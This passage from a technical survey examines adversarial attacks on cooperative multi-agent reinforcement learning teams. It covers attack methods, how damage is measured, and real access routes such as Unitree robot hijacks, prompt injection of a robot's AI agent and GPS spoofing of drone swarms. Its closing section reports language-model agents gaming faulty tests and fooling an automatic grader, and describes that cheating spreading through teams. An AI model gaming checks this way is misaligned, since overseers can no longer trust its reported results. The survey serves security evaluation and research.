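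Each entry comes from only 32 games. A team with a 9% chance of winning each game would still lose all 32 about one time in twenty. Guo and colleagues infer that QMIX withstands a traitor better than MAPPO because QMIX won two games on 11m and MAPPO won none, but a difference of two wins is weak evidence.

### Changing fewer things at once

The study of 18 tasks by Li, Mao and colleagues separates the assumptions better. They trained each team in many variants, changing one training setting at a time, then froze each variant and exposed it to 13 kinds of disturbance. Six altered observations and six altered actions. Each group of six covered random, greedy and learned disturbances, applied either to one agent with a budget of 0.2 or to all agents with a budget of 0.1. The thirteenth varied the environment, for example by changing an object's mass.

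A team's robustness when one agent was disturbed was a poor predictor of its robustness when all agents were. Li, Mao and colleagues think this explains why an older defence, which trains against small disturbances to every agent, fails when one agent is disturbed strongly.

Training settings also affected robustness, and in half of the tasks they had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm. Parameter sharing reduced robustness on average, though it helped in teams of similar agents. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35%. The MAPPO teams attacked in two different papers may therefore differ greatly in robustness.

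Li, Mao and colleagues also measured how well a team recovers. They ended the disturbance, started a new episode from the resulting state, and recorded the team's reward from there. Some teams coped with constant disturbance but couldn't recover from an unusual state, and others did the reverse. Measuring reward only during an attack leaves out any loss that occurs after it ends.

*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) used the same iterative gradient method to alter observations, actions or both, on teams of three or six predators chasing prey. The observation budget was 0.02 and the action budget was 0.05. Altering both did more damage than altering either alone in 10 of 12 settings, but the joint attack could use both budgets.

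In all 12 settings, their random baseline, which adds random signs to the observations, lowered the reward more than the gradient-based observation attack did. For example, with all three agents attacked, the reward of a team trained with the FACMAC algorithm fell from 194.7 to 180.6 under random signs, but only to 189.2 under the gradient attack. Many of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes. Still, a reader who saw only the gradient attack's results would probably attribute the damage to its use of gradients to choose the perturbations.

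### AdapAM: a different agent at every step

Chen and colleagues' AdapAM, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, chooses a new target at every time step. It has four parts:

1. **Copying the team.** The attacker records the agents' observations and actions and trains a surrogate of each agent by adversarial imitation. One network proposes actions, while a second tries to tell them apart from the recorded ones. The first improves by fooling the second.
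2. **Choosing an agent and an action.** A network reads the state of the environment and picks an agent. Another reads the state and that choice, then picks a harmful action for the agent. With nine agents and 15 actions each, this replaces one choice among 135 combinations with a choice among nine and another among 15.
3. **Inducing the action.** The attacker uses the surrogate to find a false observation õ that minimises ‖o − õ‖ + f(õ). Here f(õ) is the amount by which the best other action outscores the target action, or zero if the target leads. If "forward" scores 1.2 and the target "backward" scores 0.6, f is 0.6. The first term keeps the change small.
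4. **Learning from the result.** The real agent receives õ and picks its own action. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's, and it uses this reward to improve its choices in the second part.

Unlike Lin and colleagues' attack, AdapAM trains with the perturbations in place, so it gains nothing by choosing actions that it can't induce.

The attacker can override the agents' actions during preparation and reads the state at deployment to choose its target, despite the "strict black-box" label.

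The main comparison uses QMIX teams on four SMAC maps, two football tasks and two navigation tasks, with attacks at every step. MASafe, named after Guo and colleagues' framework, adds random changes to every agent's observations, though the original used FGSM. AMCA searches for important agents and alters their observations. AMI controls the actions of one fixed agent, and Lin and colleagues' attack alters the observations of one fixed agent. The table gives the team's average reward and, for tasks where winning is defined, the share of games won in brackets.

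| Task | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | 20 (100%) | 9.02 (0%) | 9.36 (0%) | 10.34 (0%) | 12.27 (17%) | 13.68 (25%) |
| SMAC 8m | 20 (100%) | 9.57 (0%) | 11.08 (6%) | 12.36 (17%) | 13.30 (25%) | 14.56 (32%) |
| SMAC bane_vs_bane | 20 (100%) | 13.21 (22%) | 12.25 (16%) | 14.63 (30%) | 15.52 (36%) | 16.02 (43%) |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 (94%) | 13.87 (28%) | 13.19 (23%) | 14.94 (31%) | 15.68 (39%) | 16.78 (47%) |
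| Football, counterattack | 5.21 (100%) | 0.56 (0%) | 0.59 (0%) | 0.69 (2%) | 0.95 (5%) | 1.08 (6%) |
| Football, three against one | 5.43 (100%) | 0.99 (0%) | 1.07 (0%) | 1.21 (12%) | 1.37 (16%) | 1.67 (21%) |
| Navigation, spread | −547.0 | −1,059.5 | −1,056.9 | −1,018.5 | −1,006.2 | −968.3 |
| Navigation, reference | −9.7 | −38.8 | −37.7 | −36.6 | −36.8 | −35.1 |

On 1c3s5z, where the team has nine units, AdapAM, which alters observations, reduces the team's win rate to 0%. AMI, which fully controls one agent's actions, reduces it to 17%. These results don't contradict the earlier argument that controlling an agent's actions is at least as harmful as altering its observations, because that argument assumes both attackers target the same agent at the same time steps with the same knowledge. AdapAM and AMI share only the time steps.

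Li and colleagues restricted AMI's attacker to one fixed agent and that agent's observations, while AdapAM's attacker can see the whole state and switch to whichever agent matters most at that moment. Suppose three robots cross a narrow bridge one after another. An attacker with permanent control of the third robot can drive only that robot off the bridge. An attacker that misleads one robot per step but can switch between robots can make each one fall off during its own crossing.

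A fair test of action control would give the attacker the same view of the state as AdapAM and let it set the action of any one agent at each step. The attacker could then choose the same actions that AdapAM induces, so the best such attack would do at least as much damage. Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this attacker. It shows that an attacker that chooses its target and sees the state can do more damage than one with full control of a single fixed agent.

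Calling AdapAM an attack on one agent can also be misleading. It alters one agent's observation per step, but over a game it may alter the observations of all nine, so the attacker needs access to every agent's sensors. Switching between agents may also help it avoid detection. Kazari and colleagues' detector averages each agent's recent behavior, and an agent misled for only a few steps will have a fairly normal average. On 1c3s5z, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.57 for AdapAM and 0.72 for AMI, meaning AdapAM was harder to detect.

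### Which agent the attacker gets

Lin and colleagues always attacked the same agent. Pham and colleagues described their work as the first to consider which agent to attack, and later attacks used more elaborate methods to choose the agent.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the worst combination of agents and actions at each step. Their method starts with 400 random candidates, each a list of agents with their actions. It mixes candidates to produce new ones and keeps those with the lowest estimated team return. The estimates come from a separate network trained on games that include random actions, since QMIX's own network is unreliable when agents misbehave. The attacker then alters observations to induce the chosen actions. Unlike an attacker trained for a fixed set of agents, it can change how many agents it attacks from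 one step to the next without retraining.

This search becomes hard in large teams. A team of 64 agents contains about 4.4 billion groups of eight, too many to train a hostile policy for each. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the damage instead. They use records of normal play to train a network that predicts each agent's return under the worst attack, given whether the attacker controls that agent and what share of the team the attacker controls. The attacker then selects agents one at a time, always choosing the one that most lowers the team's predicted return. A second version uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole selection. The attacker trains a hostile policy only for the selected agents.

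In a simulated battle between two large teams, the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the damage from attacks that the researchers trained. The table compares the reward after a random selection with the lower of the two versions' rewards.

| Team size | Agents controlled | Random selection | Chosen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 72 |
| 64 | 32 | −153 | −930 |
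| 144 | 18 | 731 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 | −1,809 | −2,838 |

The choice of which agents to compromise matters a great deal when the attacker controls half of the team, but with eight of 64 agents the difference it makes is well within the variation between runs. Position explains part of the effect, because agents near the enemy contribute more to the fight than those deep in the crowd. A simple rule that picks the agents with the most neighbours did little better than random selection, since it favours the middle of the crowd. These attackers need records of the whole team and its starting positions, as well as full control of the agents they select.

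Choosing targets well also helps attackers who know much less. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the alignment network to pick targets for Hadamard perturbations increased the loss by an average of 11.5 percentage points in foraging and about six points in the warehouse and combat tasks.

When an attacker can only hijack whichever robot it happens to reach, the relevant figure is the damage averaged over which agent is compromised. An operator who needs a worst case needs the figure for the agent whose compromise does the most damage.

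### How many agents, and how large a team

Guo, Liu and Zhou varied both the number of agents attacked and the size of the team. Their joint attack picked its targets at random at each step. Against FACMAC teams, it reduced the reward by the following amounts:

| Agents attacked | Team of three | Team of six |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Two | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Three | 9.9% | 4.8% |

Attacking one agent did about four times as much damage in a team of three predators as in a team of six. The smaller team also suffered more when the same fraction was attacked, with damage of 5.2% for one agent in three and 3.0% for two in six. But the six predators also chased two prey instead of one and received longer observations, so team size may not explain the whole difference.

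Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Under AdapAM, teams of fewer than ten agents won no games, while a team of 27 marines won 28%. On both large SMAC maps, random changes to every agent's observations did more damage than carefully chosen changes to one agent at a time. The larger maps also involve different battles, so a cleaner test would add agents while keeping the task equally difficult.

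### Time steps and perturbation size

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the share of time steps attacked. Yuan and colleagues' ROMANCE teams won 83% of their games against attackers that forced between four and eight actions per game. Chen and colleagues attacked ROMANCE teams at every step, and the ROMANCE training hardly helped. Under the AMI attack, these teams won 19% of games on the 1c3s5z map and 22% on 8m, compared with 17% and 25% for ordinary QMIX teams. The attacks also differ in kind, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

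The share of time steps attacked doesn't fully describe how much an attacker interferes. AdapAM and MASafe both attack "100% of time steps", but over 100 steps with nine agents, AdapAM alters 100 observations and MASafe alters 900.

The attacks in Chen and colleagues' table also used perturbations of different sizes. On 1c3s5z, the largest change to any input was 0.14 for AdapAM, 0.19 for Lin and colleagues' attack, 0.25 for AMCA and 0.35 for MASafe. AdapAM's lead there can't be due to larger perturbations. But MASafe's lead on the two largest maps could be partly due to its larger perturbations, as well as to the number of agents it altered.

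A perturbation budget ε is hard to interpret without the scale of the input. If a sensor measures distances up to 10 metres and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 50 centimetres. If it rescales them to between −1 and 1, the same ε allows only 25 centimetres.

### When the win rate reaches zero

Once an attack has reduced a team's win rate to zero, a stronger attack can't reduce it further. On 1c3s5z, AdapAM, MASafe and AMCA all reduce it to 0%, so they can be compared only by the reward the team still earns. In Guo and colleagues' tests on 2s3z, QMIX won no games with either a traitor or flipped rewards, but the team destroyed an average of 1.3 of the five enemy units with a traitor and almost none with flipped rewards.

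Other measures, such as the number of survivors, can also miss damage when used alone. On 11m, the QMIX team trained on flipped rewards ran away and never won, but it lost an average of 2.1 marines per game, about as many as the 2.0 it lost when nobody attacked.

Guo, Liu and Zhou deliberately chose a fairly weak attack, because a very destructive one would leave no room to measure what a joint attack adds, a problem they call a saturation effect. However, the joint attack never reduced the reward by more than 10%, and a drop that small is hard to measure precisely when rewards vary widely between episodes. Testing each attack at several budgets, from harmless to very destructive, would avoid both problems.

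An attack can appear to do little damage because the team already performs poorly without it. On the six-predator task, the MADDPG team earned a reward of 34 without an attack, compared with 312 for the FACMAC team. The joint attack reduced MADDPG's reward by at most 2.4%, but this is weak evidence that the team was robust.

### Harm that the reward does not show

All the damage described so far is lost reward, lost games or delay. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines teams that also have safety limits. Such a team receives a reward for its task and a separate safety cost for dangerous behavior, and it learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost below a threshold.

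Safety limits often force a team to give up some reward. Suppose the box-pushing team earns 10 per step when it keeps to a speed limit but could earn 12 by exceeding it. An attacker who makes the team exceed the limit raises both the reward and the danger, so anyone who measures damage as lost reward would conclude that the attack had helped.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong's attack, MinMax, alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents. It first looks for the actions by those agents that would most raise the predicted safety cost, assuming their teammates respond as helpfully as they can within set limits. It then searches for small perturbations to each compromised agent's observations that bring its output close to its target action. The attacker needs access to the policies' parameters and the networks that predict cost.

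One test used a simulated robotic hand with six agents and ε = 0.06. Without an attack, a team trained with MAPPO-Lag, a version of MAPPO with safety limits, earned a reward of 618.7 at a safety cost of 0.0. The safety cost rose to 8.3 with one compromised agent and 21.4 with three, while the reward rose slightly, to 619.3 and 626.6. An operator who monitored only the reward would have missed the increase in safety cost.

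The table gives the safety cost for all four training algorithms. It shows the version of MinMax that aims directly for a high cost.

| Algorithm | No attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Random noise, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 |

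Random noise did not change MAPPO-Lag's safety cost, so MinMax's targeting clearly mattered there. Against HASAC-Lag and MACPO, noise in three agents' observations was about as dangerous as MinMax, but it also lowered the reward. MinMax did not lower the reward, so its advantage against those two teams was that it hid the harm.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong also prove a limit on how much danger such an attack can add. If the attacker alters m agents' observations with budget ε for one step, starting from state s, the expected long-run safety cost rises by at most

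2m²ε · L · c · (p(s) + γ/(1 − γ)).

L measures how sharply an agent's policy can respond to a small change in its observation, c caps how much one agent can affect the safety cost, and p(s) is the highest probability, over all joint actions, of moving from s to an unsafe state. The limit is proportional to the budget ε and to the square of the number of agents m. For an attack that lasts a whole episode, the limit also has a term that grows with m³ε², because the attack gradually takes the team into states it would not otherwise visit.

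Zhu, Jiang and Kong suggest, based on an upper bound, that compromising more agents may do more harm than using larger perturbations. But an upper bound only limits how much harm an attack can do. A limit of 100m², where m is the number of compromised agents, would still hold if every attack raised the cost by 1, however many agents it involved.

The measured increase in cost grew much more slowly than the square of the number of compromised agents. With quadratic growth, three compromised agents would add nine times as much cost as one. They added 2.6 times as much for MAPPO-Lag, 3.2 times for WCMASAC, 2.4 times for HASAC-Lag and 1.6 times for MACPO.

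A larger perturbation budget (ε) didn't always help the attacker. MinMax did the most harm to WCMASAC at around ε = 0.06 when it altered two or three agents, and did less at larger budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as ε grows. The decline must come from MinMax failing to find the best perturbations, so low reported damage at a high budget isn't evidence that the team is robust.

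### What a damage figure has to state

Even when the attack is fully described, a test needs a baseline to show how much of the damage an ordinary fault would have caused. In Lin and colleagues' test of direct control, random actions alone reduced the reward by 84% as much as the strongest attack did. Another baseline is the team's performance without the agent. Removing it without retraining the others shows how well the existing team manages, while training a smaller team from the start shows how well a team of that size could do.

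A damage figure is comparable with others only if it comes with:

- the team's size, training algorithm and main settings, its result without an attack, and whether it trained with attackers;
- what the attacker could see and control, separately for preparation and deployment;
- which agents it attacked, who or what chose them, and how many different agents it reached over an episode;
- the number of time steps attacked and the size of each change, in units that mean something for the task;
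- reward or win rate, any safety cost, and the time taken to finish, with the number of episodes and the spread of results;
- the results with the same agent removed, idle and acting at random, and, for observation attacks, with random noise of the same size.

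## Which threat models fit teams that are actually deployed?

A damage figure matters to an operator only if a real attacker could get the access that the attack assumes. Researchers disagree about which kinds of access are realistic.

Li and colleagues, who designed AMI, call observation attacks "highly impractical". They argue that someone attacking a self-driving car this way would need the weights of its network and would have to alter arbitrary pixels of its camera feed at every time step. They think gaining control of one agent is much easier, because an attacker can join many systems legitimately.

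By contrast, Chen and colleagues, who designed AdapAM, consider it a strong assumption that an attacker can choose an agent's actions, and one that rarely holds in practice. They think it is more realistic that an attacker can only disturb observations, for example by putting a patch on a camera.

Neither paper offers evidence about attackers' access. Li and colleagues showed that a hostile e-puck2 robot can mislead real teammates, but they operated that robot themselves. Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM only in simulated games, where software delivers the false observations. A patch on a camera is a poor substitute for these observations because it stays the same, while AdapAM computes a new perturbation at every step, often for a different agent. Chen and colleagues also argue that attackers rarely control an agent's actions, but their own attacker chooses actions during preparation. To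 explain how, they suggest that a driver could override an autonomous car, which undercuts their argument because the driver would have that control.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* ranks an attack that needs only observations as more plausible than one that also needs actions, and both as more plausible than one that needs the weights. The paper compares Misalign to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone reads and alters data in transit, and Hadamard to the spoofing of GPS or lidar. But Andam and colleagues explicitly set aside how the attacker comes to alter the observations, which is often the harder part. A robot that reads its own camera and picks its own action sends no observations over a link, so the man-in-the-middle comparison fits only teams that send observations to a server or to other agents.

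### Where learned teams run outside simulation

In one well-documented deployment, 67 controllers set the speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*). The system went live on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

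The controllers share one network, trained with MAPPO in a traffic simulator. Each receives five numbers: the traffic's speed and occupancy (roughly, how densely vehicles fill the road) at its own sensor, the same two readings for the next controller upstream, and the speed limit the next controller downstream intends to post. Every 30 seconds it picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph, which is then checked against fixed rules. The rules left the choice unchanged in 81% of decisions in one direction and 87% in the other, and most corrections were on stretches with a lower legal maximum.

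Each controller learned from its own reward, so this is not a cooperative team in the strict sense of sharing one reward. However, part of each controller's reward encourages neighbours to coordinate, and the shared network makes the system resemble the teams in the attack literature.

Deployed teams trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning seem to be rare. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies of reinforcement learning for connected devices, including traffic and building control, have never left simulation. It cites two surveys that reached a similar conclusion about power grids, smart factories, connected vehicles and robots. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) reports the same for multi-agent learning in connected cars. Even for single cars, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes direct deployment of driving policies built on foundation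 models on full-scale vehicles as very limited. Companies and armed forces may, however, run learned teams that they have never described in public.

Few learned teams are deployed, so the evidence about what an attacker can reach comes mostly from robots, drones and cars that did not learn as a team. This evidence can't show how badly a learned team would perform after an attacker gained that access.

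### Routes of access

The simplest way for an attacker to control an agent is to own it. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies cars that share lidar data to detect objects hidden from their own sensors. The attacker uses one participating car to make other cars detect vehicles that don't exist or miss ones that do. Every participant installs the perception model, so the attacker also has white-box knowledge of it. Encrypting the link doesn't help, because the attacker falsifies the data before the car encrypts it.

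In simulated traffic, the attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time. The researchers then equipped three real vehicles with lidar and Baidu's Apollo driving software, and found that the attacks ran fast enough to trigger hazards such as hard braking. Speed was a serious constraint because a lidar produces a new frame about every 100 milliseconds, and the attacker has to send its false data before it has seen what the other cars recorded for that frame. So it prepares each attack using the previous frame and then adjusts it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise Tu and colleagues' earlier attack on shared perception for assuming the attacker already has everyone's current data. The same objection applies to Misalign, which reads all the agents' current observations before it computes a perturbation.

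When the honest cars compared maps of free and occupied areas, they detected 91.5% of the attacks, with false alarms in about 3% of cases. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) has since presented an attack that shifts the reported positions of objects while evading anomaly detection.

An attacker who can't join a team may be able to hijack one of its machines. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth from anyone who had the encryption keys, which were built into the firmware and had already leaked. Commands hidden in those settings ran with full privileges. The US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), confirms the flaw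 and the affected models.

The researchers' claim that infected robots could infect others nearby attracted the most attention, but the proof of concept they published only rebooted a robot. Unitree announced later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

A second takeover followed in August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Olivier Laflamme combined several flaws to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, and that a compromised G1 could attack another. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse. Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service that had exposed the key needed for the attack. The flaws in the robot's own Bluetooth software are harder to fix, and INCIBE's official record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists the G1 EDU as affected up to firmware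 version 1.5.2.

An attacker with full privileges can control the robot's actions and read its sensor data and any policy stored on it. Laflamme says an attacker could also replace the onboard AI models and tamper with perception. These cases support AMI's assumption about the attacker's access at deployment. But they don't involve teammates, and the attacker doesn't get the simulator in which AMI's attacker practises.

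On some robots, a false input can itself lead to a takeover. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree robots, feeding it text that it treated as instructions, and gaining full control of the machine. A perturbation budget is meaningless for this kind of attack.

An attacker can spoof a sensor without any access to the machine. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver may lock on to a stronger false signal. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) examines how spoofing one drone affects a swarm. In its example, five drones approach an obstacle, and the fifth is about to pass it on the right. A false signal makes the fourth drone drift away by a few metres. The fifth drone's own GPS signal is good, but its control rule pulls it towards the fourth to keep the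 formation together, and it flies into the obstacle.

Yao and colleagues used two search methods to look for attacks on two standard swarm algorithms. The better method found a successful attack in 60.2% of missions under one algorithm and 86.5% under the other. Defences designed for single drones often ignore GPS errors below about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS is no more accurate than that. But the missions were simulated, and hand-written rules controlled the drones. The attacker also knows the swarm's route, the obstacle's position and the control algorithm, although it needs no policy parameters and can't interfere with the drones' messages.

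An attacker who wants to spoof only one drone has to avoid capturing others nearby. Yao and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that a weak enough signal won't capture a receiver two metres away. They also mention a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of jamming, which drowns out the real signal. The crash is evidence that radio interference can bring down many drones at once, but not that anyone has steered a swarm by spoofing.

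The threat model with the least evidence behind it is an attacker who intercepts links between teammates. Both the drone study and the car study assume that encryption keeps outsiders from altering messages. That assumption fails if the encryption is bad, and the key that Laflamme obtained did unlock two of the G1's communication channels. But altering what one robot tells another during a task would take more than that. Sending false messages as a member of the team is easier.

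It can be easier for an attacker to record a robot's observations than to tamper with the robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sends sensor and status data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. Anyone with access to those servers might obtain recorded observations, although one transmission every five minutes may capture little of what a policy does when it acts several times a second.

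Attackers can sometimes get a policy without breaking into anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published the algorithm that runs on Interstate 24, along with inputs and outputs recorded during a morning rush hour and instructions for reproducing the decisions. This gives anyone white-box knowledge of the policy, or at least unlimited queries, unless the operators have since changed it. The operators had issued 16 software releases by December 2024.

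Encrypted firmware offers less protection than it seems to. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly reversed the encryption on the G1. In February 2026, INCIBE reported in *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that an outsider could recover the key protecting Unitree's firmware updates and use it to alter an update that a robot would trust. At that time, no way to get such an update into the delivery process had been publicly documented.

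That is also the closest documented case to a corrupted training pipeline, though not a very close one, because someone who slips an altered policy into an update replaces the result of training without touching the rewards. None of these incidents involved poisoned rewards or training data. The Interstate 24 team trained in its own simulator and tested each release for about a month on live data before handing it over for acceptance tests. An outsider would struggle to get into that process. A careless or dishonest insider could compromise it more easily, and a month of tests might well miss a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them.

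### Control against knowledge

The table combines what an attacker controls with what it knows. "Plausible" means someone has demonstrated the access on real equipment, or ordinary participation provides it. "Conditional" means the access depends on a particular design or mistake. These ratings are judgements, and one new disclosure could change several of them.

| Control | Little knowledge of the policies | Recordings, or a simulator with the team in it | The policies' parameters |
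|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's actions | Plausible: one hijacked machine is enough | Conditional: the attacker must buy or copy the team to practise on it | Conditional: the machine must store a network that its teammates share |
| One agent's messages | Plausible: a participant can send anything | Plausible: a participant can record what others send | Plausible: participants may have to install the shared model |
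| One sensor of one agent | Plausible for GPS, which lacks authentication | Conditional: the attacker needs routes or simulation data | Conditional: the owner must publish the policy, or the attacker must capture a copy |
| Every input of one agent | Conditional: this takes access to the machine's software | Conditional: the same access, and time to record | Conditional: the same access, and a policy stored on the machine |
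| Every agent's inputs at every step, with sensors on board | Implausible: the attacker must reach every machine | Implausible: it must also read every machine in time | Implausible: parameters give no access to sensors |
| Every agent's inputs at every step, through one central feed | Conditional: the attacker must break into the feed | Conditional: the same break-in also supplies recordings | Conditional: the server must hold the policies, or the owner must publish them |
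| Rewards or data during training | Conditional: the attacker must supply or edit the data | Conditional: it must work inside the training system | Conditional: the same access, and a copy of the network |

By this measure, Li and colleagues are right that controlling one agent is practical and right to doubt arbitrary changes to a whole observation, since an attacker who can rewrite all of a machine's inputs has usually broken into its software and could choose its actions directly. But their objection doesn't cover GPS spoofing, which changes a few inputs from outside and doesn't require the model's weights. Chen and colleagues may be right that hijackings are rare, and security researchers carried out the takeovers described above. But the researchers did gain control, and that kind of access is better documented than the access AdapAM needs.

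A threat model that combines white-box knowledge with a single spoofed sensor fits Interstate 24, where the knowledge is freely available and spoofing the sensor is the hard part. An attacker there doesn't need the skill to steal a network, so white-box knowledge doesn't imply the ability to fake more than one reading. Suppose traffic is flowing at 65 mph and one controller's sensor falsely reports 15. If the controller responds by posting 30 mph, a safety rule prevents the next controller upstream from posting more than 40, the one after that more than 50, and the third more than 60. One false reading then slows traffic at four successive signs, about half a mile apart.

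Another rule is meant to keep posted limits close to the actual speed of traffic. If an attacker forced the policy to choose 30 while the sensor correctly reported 65, this rule would raise the limit to 70, provided the sign downstream showed at least 60. If the attacker instead made the sensor report 15, the rule would leave the limit at 30, because it uses the same sensor. This is an exception to the principle that controlling actions is at least as harmful as controlling observations. The principle assumes that the attacker's chosen action reaches the environment, but here the rule can change it first. The exception is narrow, because an attacker who controlled only the policy's output could still choose 40, which the rule doesn't correct. A safeguard that compared neighbouring sensors would remove this exception.

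Knowing the weights adds little to this attack. Anyone who understands that the system slows drivers ahead of congestion can guess what a false report of congestion will do. The attacker would still have to tamper with a roadside radar or its data, which none of the incidents above involved. The system also averages readings over 90 seconds, so a brief disturbance would have much less effect.

For a robot with many inputs, the weights are more useful, because they show which sensor is worth spoofing. In the earlier box-pushing example, an attacker who can spoof only agent 3's first input can flip agent 3's action by lowering that input by just over 0.3. The third input has only a quarter of the weight, so an attacker who can spoof only that input would have to lower it by more than 1.2, from 0.4 to below −0.8. This is impossible on a sensor that reports values between 0 and 1, however well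 the attacker knows the network.

Misalign and Hadamard, in their standard form, perturb every agent at every step. If the sensors are on board, the attacker needs access to each machine. A jammer can affect a whole area, as happened in Hong Kong, but these attacks require a different, chosen error for each agent. A worm that spread through a fleet of robots could deliver those errors, but it would also give the attacker control of every robot's actions, leaving little reason to use small perturbations.

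Central systems are more exposed. On Interstate 24, the readings for all 67 controllers pass through one traffic management system, so an attacker in the right place could read and alter every observation, as in the man-in-the-middle comparison. The proposed speed limits travel back over the same connection, so the attacker could probably replace them outright, subject to the final checks in the traffic centre's software, and would need small perturbations only to avoid suspicion. For most operators, experiments that perturb every agent are therefore better read as tests of a compromised server than of a compromised agent.

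### Teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents are much more widely used than teams of learned robots. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites company reports of up to 100 sub-agents working under the model Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 under K2.6. Members of these teams take each other's messages and finished work as input, so a bad member can influence the others without tampering with their sensors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this influence using programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work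 of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% if honest members posted warnings. Cheating can also spread without a planted cheater. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind had 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

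As in AMI, the models' weights were fixed and one member changed what the others did through inputs that nobody had tampered with. Testing each member alone would have missed most of the cheating. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Vaid's agents had not learned to work as a team, and nobody had trained the planted cheater to do as much harm as possible, so 30% is not an estimate of the worst case. Cheating also raises the score that the automatic check reports, whereas most attacks on learned teams lower the reward. Agents in SMAC also can't read warnings. The results depend heavily on the model, too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.
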